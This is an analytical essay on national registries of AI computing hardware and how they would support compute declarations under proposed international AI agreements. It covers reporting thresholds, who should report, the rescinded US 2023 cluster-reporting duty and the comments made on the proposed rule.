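# National Registries of AI Compute and the Declarations They Would Support

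## Why a national declaration depends on a domestic registry

A compute registry is a government record of who holds how much computing hardware for artificial intelligence (AI), and where. "Compute" means the hardware that trains and runs AI models, or the amount of calculation that hardware can do. Companies keep the registry up to date because the law requires them to report what they own or run. A national declaration is a state's formal statement of its holdings or activities, submitted under an international agreement. Several research groups have proposed AI agreements under which states would declare their compute, usually so that each could check that the others were obeying limits on training powerful models.

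A treaty binds states, but private companies own most AI hardware. A government that does not require companies to report their hardware would have to estimate its country's holdings from company announcements, building permits and sales figures. The research group Epoch AI has tried this for the whole world. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies or to owners it could not identify. It identified the facilities for only 15 percent of the total. Epoch AI worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so a government with legal powers should do better. Still, a state that based its declaration on this kind of evidence would often know who had bought the chips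 but not where they were.

### Chips, clusters and data centers

An AI chip, such as Nvidia's H100, is a processor for the calculations that AI models need. A chip's theoretical speed is given in operations per second (OP/s), or FLOP/s when the operations use floating-point numbers, the format computers use for decimals. Speed depends on precision, the number of bits used to represent each number. An H100 does about 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and roughly double that at 8 bits, so officials could misread a reported speed by a factor of two if the operator doesn't state the precision.

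To add up different models of chip, researchers convert them into H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) defines the unit in two ways, as 989 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits and as a score of 15,824, which is the speed in trillions of FLOP/s multiplied by the number of bits (989 × 16). With the score, a chip does not look faster merely because its maker quoted the speed at a lower precision.

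A computing cluster is a set of AI chips with fast network connections between them, so that they can work on one task. A data center is a building that may house several clusters or none. Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that the world has tens of thousands of data centers, only a small fraction of which are likely to contain AI chips. A list of data centers that a government compiled from planning or electricity records would therefore be a poor substitute for a list of AI compute.

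Electricity use gives a rough idea of a site's size. Each H100 draws 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 megawatts without the rest of the equipment, and Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a site of that size draws about 10 megawatts. Officials who work from power figures need to know whether those figures cover IT power, meaning the computing equipment alone, or the whole site with its cooling.

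### From the operator to the treaty body

The information in a national declaration is handed over several times, and each handover can fail in a different way. The operator, the company that runs the machines, reports to the registrar, the office that keeps the compute registry. The registrar passes its records to the national authority, which collects domestic information for the treaty and represents the state abroad. One office may serve as both registrar and national authority. The national authority prepares the national declaration and sends it to the treaty body, the international organization or committee that examines what states submit.

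| Handover | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Operator to registrar | The operator does not know that the duty applies, miscounts, or hides a site. The owner of the chips and the company that runs them both report the same hardware, or each leaves it to the other. |
| Registrar to national authority | The registrar lacks the power to demand answers, has an incomplete list of companies to ask, or holds entries that are months old. Military and intelligence agencies may never report to the registrar at all. |
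| National authority to declaration | Agencies have counted in different units. Secrecy law bars the use of some records. Officials leave out what is inconvenient. |
| Declaration to treaty body | The declaration arrives late, or in a form too coarse for the staff to test or to compare with other states' declarations. |

Mistakes in the first row carry through to every row below it. If an operator leaves out a cluster and the registrar has no other source, the national authority will sign a false declaration in good faith.

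In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) want verifiers to check that declarations are both correct and complete. A declaration is correct if what the operator or state reported is true, which an inspector can test by visiting the reported address and counting what is there. It is complete if nothing reportable is missing. Because an omitted item has no reported address to visit, officials can look for gaps only by comparing the registry with another record. Scher and colleagues suggest using the sales records of chip makers, distributors and server vendors.

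Foreign governments also can't tell from outside whether a gap in a declaration is honest or deliberate. Scher and colleagues distinguish the domestic task from the international one. Domestic authorities have to find every cluster on their territory, including those of small organizations and individuals. Other states then have to satisfy themselves that the authorities neither overlooked a cluster nor concealed one. Reporting duties can also help assign blame. Baker and colleagues argue that a cloud provider or host government with suitable reporting channels should learn of a violation sooner than an international inspector would, so its silence could suggest complicity. A government without a registry can say it didn't know, and other states would struggle to tell whether that was true.

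### What the proposals require of domestic authorities

The draft by Scher and colleagues describes the domestic registry in the most detail. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and want to halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every cognitive task. Under the draft, anyone who held a cluster above a low threshold, 16 H100-equivalents, would have to declare it to domestic authorities. Within 120 days of the agreement taking effect, each state would send the treaty body a register of these clusters, listing the location, type, quantity and network connections of the chips, plus serial numbers where available. It would then send an updated register at least every 90 days.

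Under their timetable for finding the hardware, authorities would begin monitoring clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100. Holders of smaller covered clusters should also have reported by day 100, but authorities would have until the second year to find those who had not. The first register is due at day 120, so it could well be missing some of the smallest clusters. They also assume that authorities will already be monitoring clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents before the agreement takes effect. A government that opened its registry on the day of entry into force would have little chance of meeting the first two dates.

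Scher and Thiergart propose a lighter version in which states would report which data centers house AI chips, count the chips and keep a registry current. Inspectors would visit to confirm that a random sample of the chips was there. In November 2024 they rated such a registry highly feasible within a year. They also expected it to be hard to start, since millions of chips were already in use and they knew of no central tracking beyond public estimates. Baker and colleagues would have organizations with thousands of AI chips declare both what they own and what they use it for. Listing individual chips is optional in their scheme, though they think it would make checking easier.

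*Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 paper by Harack, Trager and colleagues for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, urges states to expand their tracking of AI chips and the equipment used to make them. A single state or a small group of states could begin without waiting for a treaty.

Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes building international AI regulation directly on national regulation. Governments would first regulate the largest AI developers on their own territory. An International AI Agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would then harmonize and monitor the national regimes, and only states in good standing could import the most advanced chips. Belfield thinks a minimal chip registry would need reports from only six companies: Nvidia, the chip manufacturer TSMC, Alphabet,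 Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Governments would also share some aggregated information about the data centers and large cloud jobs in their jurisdictions.

Belfield's plan, written in September 2024, started from a US duty to report large data centers, which the US government later rescinded. Its list of six companies omits AMD, Huawei and server makers such as Dell and Supermicro, all of which Scher and colleagues would ask for sales records. These omissions may be tolerable for an agency of US allies without China, the membership Belfield considers more likely, but an agreement between the United States and China could hardly leave out the chips that China makes for itself.

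Registries have broad support among people who design these agreements. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals and found a registry of chip locations in seven of them and reporting of compute use in five. They expect most existing hardware to come under control through declarations when states join, with detection used to find what remains hidden. But their comparison covers only technical feasibility, not legal or commercial obstacles. Whether a government can compel companies to report is a legal matter, so the proposals' broad support for registries is little evidence of how many states could set one up.

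### Could states do without registries?

A state that distrusts its rival may see little point in the rival's registry, because a government running a secret AI project would also control the registry and would leave the project out. Intelligence services do not need the rival's cooperation. Scher and colleagues think these services could probably find data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and that sites ten times larger are hard to hide because of their footprint and power draw. Baker and colleagues count national intelligence among six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover a whole agreement by itself. Engineers might also build chips that prove their own location or stop working without a license from an international regulator. Scher and Thiergart accept that such chips might remove the need to know where the hardware was.

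The main limit of these methods is that they can miss small sites. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, analysts can reliably find sites above about 10 megawatts in satellite images but may miss smaller ones. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 chips can be found, and expect real difficulty below 100. Scher and Thiergart would not base a verification regime on searching for secret data centers, because a state can hide AI chips among ordinary computers and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. They make an exception for agreements that concern only sites with more than about 50,000 chips.

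In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart estimated that secure chip-based methods were at least two years away. A year later, Scher and colleagues had seen no significant progress and considered two to five more years the most relevant estimate. Even then, millions of older chips would lack the new features. Technicians can retrofit a chip only if they know where it is, and an owner can decline to install new firmware. Chip-based methods therefore also need a list of existing hardware first.

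Harack and colleagues give satellites and spying a supporting role, because these methods make it harder for a state to get away with a false or partial declaration but do not reliably reveal on their own what a rival's data centers are computing. That seems right for most of the proposed agreements. If a deal covered only a few dozen enormous sites, intelligence could provide most of the evidence, and a registry would be useful but not essential. With a threshold of a thousand chips or fewer, the parties would depend heavily on what companies had told their own governments, and none of these authors would trust the declarations without further checks.

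### Where diplomacy stands

Talks between the United States and China have so far dealt with matters other than compute declarations. After a summit in September 2026, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, due to meet by November, and a communication channel for serious incidents. The two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" as their term for AI, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what notifications each side would give. The outcomes Berkowitz reported include no declaration of chips, clusters or data centers.

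The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). States could make such a promise without counting any hardware. The outlook for a broader treaty was no better that week. Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

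The detailed requests for compute declarations come from researchers. Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that the political will for the agreement they proposed did not exist. As an early step, they suggest that countries voluntarily tell one another how many data centers they have above an agreed size.

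## Choosing what must be reported and by whom

A law that sets up a compute registry has to specify what must be reported and who must report it. The law can measure hardware by the number of chips, the speed of a cluster, or the electricity demand of a building. It can instead require reports on training runs, the computations that produce or modify an AI model. Thresholds in different units can cover very different sets of companies.

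### Chips

Chips are the easiest unit to check because an inspector can count them. A count also includes chips in storage, which draw no power and belong to no cluster. Scher and colleagues would keep even broken chips registered until officials had certified their destruction.

The number of chips is a poor measure of computing power, though. Nvidia lists its current Rubin chip at 4,000 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, about four times the speed of an H100, so a threshold of 1,000 chips would cover about four times as much compute as it did two product generations ago. The word "chip" also needs a definition. Nvidia sells Rubin in racks of 72 processors, but the specifications also list 1,296 chips per rack, because that figure includes memory and other components. Officials would also have to decide which products count as AI chips. Scher and colleagues see no clear line, so they apply their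 threshold to the combined speed of any chips that someone could set up for AI work.

### Cluster speed

Speed in OP/s better reflects the ability to train a large model quickly, which is the concern most proposals are meant to address. The best-known threshold is in *Executive Order 14110*, published in the Federal Register in 2023 and since rescinded. The order covered machines in a single data center with network links of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s) and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second "for training AI". It did not specify the numerical precision of those operations.

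To convert 10^20 OP/s into a number of chips, officials must first account for sparsity, a shortcut that lets a chip skip some multiplications by zero. Makers often quote speeds that assume it. Nvidia (2024) lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits, but notes in a datasheet footnote that the speed is half as high without sparsity. That lower, "dense" speed of 989 trillion defines the H100-equivalent, and dividing 10^20 by it gives about 101,000 H100s. At 8 bits, the lowest floating-point precision the chip supports according to the research firm SemiAnalysis in *NVIDIA H100 SXM*, the number is about 50,500.

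Rubin can also compute at 4 bits, for which Nvidia lists a dense speed of 35,000 trillion FLOP/s. At that speed, about 2,900 Rubin chips, or 40 racks, would be enough.

| Speed used to reach 10^20 OP/s | H100s needed | Rubin chips needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits, dense | 101,000 | 25,000 |
| 8 bits, dense | 50,500 | 5,700 |
| 4 bits, dense | not supported | 2,900 |
| Lowest precision, with sparsity | 25,300 | 2,000 |

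A company with 10,000 Rubin chips would be at 40 percent of the threshold if it used the 16-bit speed and at 350 percent if it used the 4-bit speed. The phrase "for training AI" doesn't specify which speed to use, because Nvidia lists 4-bit speeds for training as well as for running finished models. In a proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024), the Commerce Department added the words "without sparsity" and said that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations, but it still didn't specify the precision. Depending on the precision used, the result can differ by a factor of two for H100s and almost nine for Rubin chips.

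Officials can't correct the figures afterwards with a simple rule of thumb, because sparsity doubles the H100's speed but raises Rubin's 4-bit speed by only 43 percent. Makers' comparisons can also mislead. Nvidia describes Blackwell Ultra, from the generation between the two, as 7.5 times as fast as the H100 at 4-bit work. The H100 has no 4-bit mode, so the comparison can only be with its 8-bit speed.

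Converting chips into H100-equivalents is less useful than it used to be, because the unit's two definitions can give different results for newer chips. One definition compares chips by 16-bit speed, and the other by a score that also reflects the number of bits. They agree for the H100 because halving the bits doubles its speed. Rubin is more than four times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so one Rubin chip is worth about 4 H100s by 16-bit speed but almost 9 by its score at 8 or 4 bits. The draft agreement doesn't specify which definition applies.

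A speed threshold also depends on what counts as one cluster. Suppose a company has two buildings with 60,000 H100s each and a fast link between them. Under the 2023 order these were two clusters, each too small to report when speed is measured at 16-bit precision. The 2024 proposal dropped the single-site condition and raised the network requirement to 300 Gbit/s, so the buildings would have formed one reportable cluster only if the link between them met that requirement. Scher and colleagues require only 25 Gbit/s between servers, and they also group any chips that share a location or a task, which leaves a company less room to avoid reporting by changing its network.

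### Megawatts

Power is the only one of the four units that outsiders can estimate without any help from the company, and utilities already measure it. It also dates slowly. Nvidia puts 40,000 Rubin chips in a 100 MW site, or 2.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip. Compared with a server full of H100s, that is about twice the 16-bit speed per megawatt, while the speed per chip has quadrupled. (The comparison is rough, since one power figure is for a server and the other for a whole site.)

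A site's power capacity in megawatts doesn't identify the equipment it runs. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a US government count of 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. A registry of large electricity users would include those sites alongside the AI clusters.

The number of chips per megawatt also depends on which equipment the power figure covers. Nvidia's *HGX H100 PCF Summary* gives a typical draw of 5.6 kW for a board with eight H100s, or 700 watts per chip. The complete server, which also includes ordinary processors, storage and network cards, draws up to 10.2 kW according to Nvidia, or 1.275 kW per chip. A 50 MW data center could hold 71,000 H100s at 700 watts each, but only 39,000 at 1.275 kW. The server figure is the better guide to IT power, so the table below uses it to put five thresholds on one scale. European Union rules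 use 500 kW, and US proposals have used 1 MW and 50 MW.

| Threshold | H100s | IT power | Dense speed at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 20 kW | 1.6 × 10^16 OP/s |
| 500 kW | 392 | 500 kW | 3.9 × 10^17 OP/s |
| 1 MW | 784 | 1 MW | 7.8 × 10^17 OP/s |
| 50 MW | 39,200 | 50 MW | 3.9 × 10^19 OP/s |
| 10^20 OP/s, read at 8 bits | 50,500 | 64 MW | 5.0 × 10^19 OP/s |
| 10^20 OP/s, read at 16 bits | 101,000 | 129 MW | 1.0 × 10^20 OP/s |

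These are upper estimates of power, because servers seldom run at their maximum. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 10 MW for 10,000 H100s, while the server maximum gives 12.75 MW. The differences between the thresholds are far larger than that uncertainty. The smallest cluster covered by the highest threshold is about 6,300 times the size of the smallest covered by the lowest. A 50 MW site full of H100s would stay below 10^20 OP/s at either 16-bit or 8-bit precision. If the owner replaced them with 20,000 Rubin chips, the site would use the same amount of electricity and still be below the threshold at 16 bits, but it would be at three and a half times the threshold at 8 bits.

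### Training runs

A training run is measured in total operations, and the 2023 order set its threshold at 10^26. A cluster with a theoretical speed of 10^20 OP/s would need 23 days to reach that threshold at 50 percent utilization.

Reporting by training run describes what a company did or plans to do, which is what an agreement on dangerous models would limit. It also covers work that a developer spreads over several sites. But a company with 100,000 chips would have nothing to report if it had no training plans or used the chips only to run existing models. Officials also can't verify the reported figure by walking through a building. If they want to approve runs in advance, as Scher and colleagues propose, the report has to contain an estimate, and someone has to check it later against what happened.

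The number also becomes outdated quickly, because better algorithms let developers train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. They set the prohibition slightly below DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 operations, partly as a margin for algorithmic progress. Others have chosen much higher limits. In Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the prohibitions in four proposals range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations.

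As chips get faster, more companies cross any fixed speed threshold, which gives a registrar a reason to raise it. But algorithms also improve, and lowering the threshold may then be necessary to cover smaller clusters that can train dangerous models. No choice of unit removes this conflict, but good records make it easier to change the threshold later. If operators report the model and number of their chips, the address, the network connections and the IT power, officials can work out a cluster's chip count, its power in megawatts, or its speed at whatever numerical precision the law specifies. Training runs would need a separate report.

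### The reasoning behind 16 H100s

The lowest threshold in the table comes from the training limits that Scher and colleagues want to enforce. They assume 8-bit training at 50 percent utilization, so sixteen H100s would perform about 1.6 × 10^16 useful operations per second. An undeclared cluster of that size could reach the monitoring threshold of 10^22 operations in 7.3 days, but would take an impractical two years to reach the prohibited level of 10^24.

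A limit of 16 H100s would also affect hardly any hobbyists, since that many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. A lower limit would be harder to enforce. The authors expect even 16 to be difficult, though they can imagine having to lower the limit to 8. They add a limit of 1,280 gigabytes on the chips' combined memory to make it harder to train one model across many small clusters.

One objection is that the threshold is needlessly low. At the same rate, 16 H100s would need 200 years for a run of 10^26 operations, so a government that worried only about runs of that size could leave much larger clusters alone. The threshold makes sense only together with the same proposal's limit of 10^24 operations and its ban on research into better algorithms. Baker and colleagues, who look at rules for large-scale development, consider only uses of thousands of chips for several months. The other two proposals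 that set a speed for monitoring or licensing put it at 10^17 and 10^18 FLOP/s, according to Koopmanschap and Barten, or roughly 100 and 1,000 H100s at 16 bits.

Newer chips weaken the two-year figure if officials convert them by 16-bit speed. Three Rubin chips would count as 12 H100-equivalents and stay outside the registry, yet they could reach 10^24 operations in about seven months if they trained at 4 bits with the same utilization. If officials converted by the score instead, only a single Rubin chip would stay below the threshold, and it would need 1.8 years. The score therefore preserves the original reasoning much better, and a treaty that kept the number 16 should specify the score as the conversion method.

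### Owner, data center operator, cloud provider and tenant

A single cluster may involve up to four companies. The owner buys the chips and may be a bank or leasing company. The data center operator supplies the building, power and cooling. A cloud provider runs the machines and sells access to them, and the tenant, often an AI developer, uses them. A large technology firm that trains models on its own chips in its own building fills all four roles, so it is clearly the one that should report. In other cases, who must report depends heavily on the wording of the law. The 2023 order applied to those who "acquire, develop, or possess" a large cluster, which could describe more than one of the four.

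Suppose a cluster has 120,000 H100s, with two leasing companies owning 60,000 each. A cloud provider runs the cluster in a rented hall for one AI developer, which has exclusive use of it for three years. The reporting threshold is 10^20 OP/s at 16 bits, or about 101,000 H100s. If the duty to report falls on whoever possesses the cluster, the cloud provider and the developer may each report 120,000 chips, in which case the registry will show 240,000. If the duty falls on owners, each leasing company is well below the threshold, so neither reports and the registry shows no chips.

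The company that runs the machines, here the cloud provider, is best placed to file the main report because it knows which chips are installed, where they are and how they are connected. The landlord could report a load of about 153 MW but may not know what is in the racks, and a leasing company may know what it paid for but not where it went. The threshold should apply to the whole cluster, however many owners it has. The report should also name the owners, the landlord and the main tenants, and list serial numbers so that officials can tell when two reports cover the same hardware. If each owner also filed a short report giving the number of chips it owns and the company that runs them, officials could identify an operator that had not reported.

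Training runs need a different arrangement because the tenant, who may be abroad, knows most about them. The 2023 order required the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to report large training runs by foreign customers. Foreign resellers of US cloud services would have had to report such runs to the provider, which would have passed the reports on.

### Territory or nationality

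Governments can require reporting of all hardware on their territory or of all hardware that their companies hold, wherever it is. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal leaned toward nationality. It covered organizations formed under US law, "including foreign branches", along with US citizens, permanent residents and individuals located in the country. It did not clearly cover a foreign company that directly owned a cluster in Texas.

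Nvidia is working with the company Noetra on a site in Japan with 27,500 Rubin chips, which would have a speed of 1.1 × 10^20 OP/s at 16 bits. If a US company owned a cluster of that size in Japan, it would report to Washington under a nationality rule like the 2024 proposal and to Tokyo under a Japanese territorial rule. If each government passed its own figures to a treaty body, the total would include the 27,500 chips twice. If the United States instead counted only clusters on its territory and Japan counted only those owned by Japanese companies, neither would count the chips. If the US company put the cluster in a Japanese subsidiary, the subsidiary would be an organization under Japanese law, and it would be unclear whether the parent had to report.

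Territory is a better basis for a national declaration than company nationality, because the host government can send inspectors and order a building opened, while the company's home government would need the host's permission. However, a purely territorial system would miss any clusters that companies put in countries outside the agreement. A state could close part of this gap by requiring its own companies to report foreign holdings on a separate list, kept out of the national total. The two governments could compare entries if the host was also a party to the agreement, but otherwise the separate list might be the only record.

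### Holdings spread over many small sites

A threshold for each site can miss a large company. A firm with 60,000 H100s at 200 sites, 300 at each, would use about 76 MW in total but only 383 kW per site, so it would not have to report under any of the power thresholds in the table. Slow connections between the sites would make these chips less useful for a single training run than one big cluster, though not useless. Baker and colleagues think verifiers must rule out large decentralized collections of chips as well as hidden data centers. Scher and colleagues would bar states from splitting up clusters to escape the threshold and owners from rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring.

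Lowering the threshold brings in more of these sites, but it increases the number of filers by a larger percentage than the compute reported, because each new filer has fewer chips than any existing one. Suppose, for illustration, that 10 companies have 200,000 chips each, 100 have 5,000 each and 1,000 have 100 each. Extending the duty to report from the largest group to the middle one multiplies the number of filers by 11 and adds 25 percent to the compute. Adding the smallest group then multiplies the number of filers by about 10 and adds another 4 percent to the compute.

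The burden is similar when calculated from real numbers of sites. The Commerce Department expected between zero and 15 companies to exceed its 2024 thresholds for models and clusters, with 5,000 hours of paperwork a year in total. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, roughly what a site with 100 H100s draws. Most of these hold no AI chips, but the registrar would have to contact many of them to find out which do.

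A low threshold can be worth this trouble if a few hundred chips are enough to break the agreement. For a registry meant to measure national capacity, a threshold on each company's total holdings would be more efficient. A company above it would list all its sites, however small, and count its subsidiaries' chips as its own. The firm with 200 sites would then submit one report covering 60,000 chips, and a university with a single 300-chip cluster would submit none.

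## The US reporting duty of 2023 and its rescission

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on October 30, 2023. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" to report its existence, location and total computing power. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the rule that would have written the duty into regulation.

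### What section 4.2 required

The cluster duty applied to individuals and organizations of every kind. A second duty applied only to companies developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model". This meant a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could pose a serious security risk, for example by helping non-experts make biological weapons. These companies had to report much more: their training activities, who held the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), how they protected those weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior.

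Biden left the definition of a reportable cluster to the Commerce Secretary, who was to consult the State, Defense and Energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence. Until the Secretary issued one, a cluster was reportable if it was in a single data center, had links of over 100 Gbit/s and had a capacity of 10^20 OP/s, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at 16 bits. Two machines counted as connected if a chain of fast links ran between them through other machines. Section 4.2 did not require reports to include the chip model or the precision, so the reported computing power would have given a registry little detail.

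The order also bound companies only indirectly, by instructing a cabinet member who then had to use a power granted by Congress. That power came from the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President steer private industry for national defense, for instance by making companies fill government contracts first. Under the Act's information clause, the President may "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" obtain information from any person, require reports, and inspect records, premises and property, as needed to administer the Act. The clause expressly covers studies of whether US industry can support the national defense. An earlier executive order had delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that also runs export controls.

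A right of inspection would be useful to a registrar, but the bureau did not propose to use it for clusters. The maximum fine for refusing to provide information is only $10,000, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). That was roughly a third of the price of one H100 in 2025. The Act also allows up to a year in prison for willful refusal, which may deter executives more than the fine.

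### The survey and the proposed rule

The Commerce Department had 90 days to start collecting reports. On January 26, 2024, two days before the deadline, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing dual-use models or planning to. A cloud provider or leasing company that held a large cluster but built no models of its own was not in that group, so the survey can't have been a full count of large clusters. The bureau called it a "pilot survey" in *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), its press release for the proposed rule.

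That rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), appeared in the Federal Register on September 11, 2024, and would have replaced the one-time survey with quarterly reports. Suppose it had been in force in 2025, and a US cloud provider expected to receive a cluster of 120,000 H100s that September. The deadlines below come from the proposal, but the dates of the bureau's actions are invented.

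| Date in 2025 | Step |
|---|---|
| April 15 | The company emails the bureau that it plans to acquire a large cluster. The notice must cover everything planned up to October 15. |
| May 1 | The bureau sends its questions. |
| May 31 | The company's answers are due, 30 days after it received the questions. |
| June 6 | The bureau tells the company that its answers are incomplete. |
| June 20 | The corrected answers are due, 14 days later. |
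| June 27 | The bureau asks the company to clarify a point. |
| July 4 | The clarification is due, seven days later, unless the company obtains an extension. |
| July 15 | The next quarterly notice is due. |

In this example, the first round ends only 11 days before the next notice. The company reports the planned cluster again in July and reports its arrival in October. If it then has no new clusters or large training runs, it must send an email affirming that it has nothing to report (a nil return) for each of the next seven quarters. The last is due on July 15, 2027. After that, the company does not have to report again until it has something new, even if the 120,000 chips are still running.

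The proposal was therefore better suited to tracking new clusters than to keeping a list of existing ones. Biden's order covered anyone who possessed a cluster, but the proposed regulation covered "acquiring, developing, or coming into possession of" one. Read literally, the regulation left out companies that already had a cluster when it took effect. It also did not list sales among the things to be reported. If the cloud provider had broken up its cluster and sold 12,000 chips to each of ten buyers, none of the buyers would have crossed the threshold at 16-bit precision. But the bureau's introduction to the rule included companies that had already developed clusters, and it mentioned reporting "additions, updates, or changes". A final version might have resolved the discrepancy.

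The proposal also dropped the single-site condition and raised the link speed threshold from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. A large cluster with 200 Gbit/s links would have met the interim definition but not the proposed one.

The bureau's planned questions also did not fit the owners of hardware. The proposal required questions on four topics: training activities and their security, the ownership and protection of model weights, red-team results, and other information about model safety or national security concerns. Apart from national security concerns, these topics are all about models. The list was a minimum, so the bureau could have added questions about a cluster's address and speed, which the order required reports to include. But the proposal did not require the bureau to add them, and a cloud provider with no models of its own would have had little to report on the listed topics.

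More than seven months after sending out a mandatory survey, the bureau published an estimate that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. The bureau may have given a wide range to protect the companies' answers. If not, it still did not know after the survey whether any company qualified.

### The arguments over the rule

Commerce officials argued for the rule on defense grounds. They said makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were starting to build AI into their products, so the government needed to know how many US companies were developing powerful models or had the hardware to do so. This information would help it decide whether to stimulate development, judge whether the models were reliable and secure enough for defense use, and prepare for hostile states or groups that used such models. The need to know who had the hardware justified asking about clusters,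 since a company with 100,000 idle chips could become a developer within weeks.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, wanted the bureau to go further. Its comment, *Input on Federal AI Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), asked for a registry of large clusters that would list the individual chips in them. Data centers would report the type and number of their chips, chip makers would report large sales and identify the buyers, and developers would report which hardware they had trained on. Large holders would also report chips they resold. The bureau could then compare the three sets of records, and employees could confidentially report what their company had left out. This comes close to what a national declaration would need. However, the comment kept the interim definition of a cluster, so data centers would not have reported smaller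 holdings, though these would still have appeared in chip makers' reports.

The strongest general complaint about the legal basis came later, from outside the consultation. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, objects that presidents of both parties have turned a law for wartime mobilization into a general tool of economic intervention. Grabow's main concern is subsidies for favored industries, and a questionnaire is a much milder intervention. Congress also wrote industry studies into the Act, and the bureau had long conducted them. The complaint applies more strongly to the quarterly rule than to the 2024 survey, because a study normally ends, whereas the rule would have created an ongoing duty for a whole industry. But the Act does allow the President to require reports by regulation, so the government would have had a respectable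 case. No court had to decide the matter, because the department never issued a final rule.

The three large trade associations that commented objected mainly to the burden and did not challenge the use of the Act. The bureau's estimate of 5,000 hours a year comes to 333 hours for each of 15 companies, or 83 hours per quarterly report. CCIA's *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) called that figure a vast underestimate. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024) agreed, citing its members' experience, and worried about start-ups. Both wanted reports once or twice a year, and CCIA wanted 60 days instead of 30 to answer questions. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted only annual reports, saying that a company would otherwise have to coordinate its computing, modeling, red-teaming, forecasting and legal teams four times a year.

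None of the three offered its own estimate, but they were probably right that 83 hours was optimistic for a report on model safety. Even at ten times that figure, the reports would have occupied fewer than two full-time employees at each company. Reaching the threshold would have taken 101,000 H100s, which cost about $3 billion at 2025 prices, so start-ups without that kind of money would have had nothing to file. Most of the work the Chamber described concerns models, so its complaint hardly applies to a registry limited to hardware, because a company that runs a cluster already knows its address, chips and network.

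Annual reports would be too infrequent for a treaty such as the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which requires an updated register at least every 90 days. A government that heard from its companies once a year would be sending the treaty body figures up to a year old. CCIA suggested a better way to save effort. It found the proposal unclear about previously reported clusters that were still running, and suggested that companies only affirm their continued operation. The Chamber and SIIA asked for clarification on the same point. A short confirmation each quarter would take little effort, and it would have closed the largest gap in the proposal if the bureau had also required it from every company that still held a cluster.

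Data security was the most practical objection. All three associations wanted the bureau to clarify that the reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The bureau had promised to treat the information as confidential under the Act, but it planned to receive notices by ordinary email. SIIA pointed out that encrypting an attachment and sending the password in a second email does not help if an attacker already has access to the mailbox. Citing recent breaches of government-held data, it recommended a secure portal, an isolated storage system and strict limits on what the bureau collected. A portal would easily fix the email problem, but any registry would still carry some risk, because a list of the country's largest AI clusters and their defenses would interest foreign spies wherever the government kept it. Collecting less information about security measures would reduce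 the damage from a leak without making the hardware count less accurate.

### Cloud providers as record keepers

Many developers rent their compute, so cloud providers know a good deal about who is using how much. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes formally requiring these providers to keep records on their customers, as banks do. A regulator would deal with a small number of providers instead of every AI developer. The records would help it follow trends in AI development, link heavy use to a real person or company, and trace who was responsible after an accident or crime.

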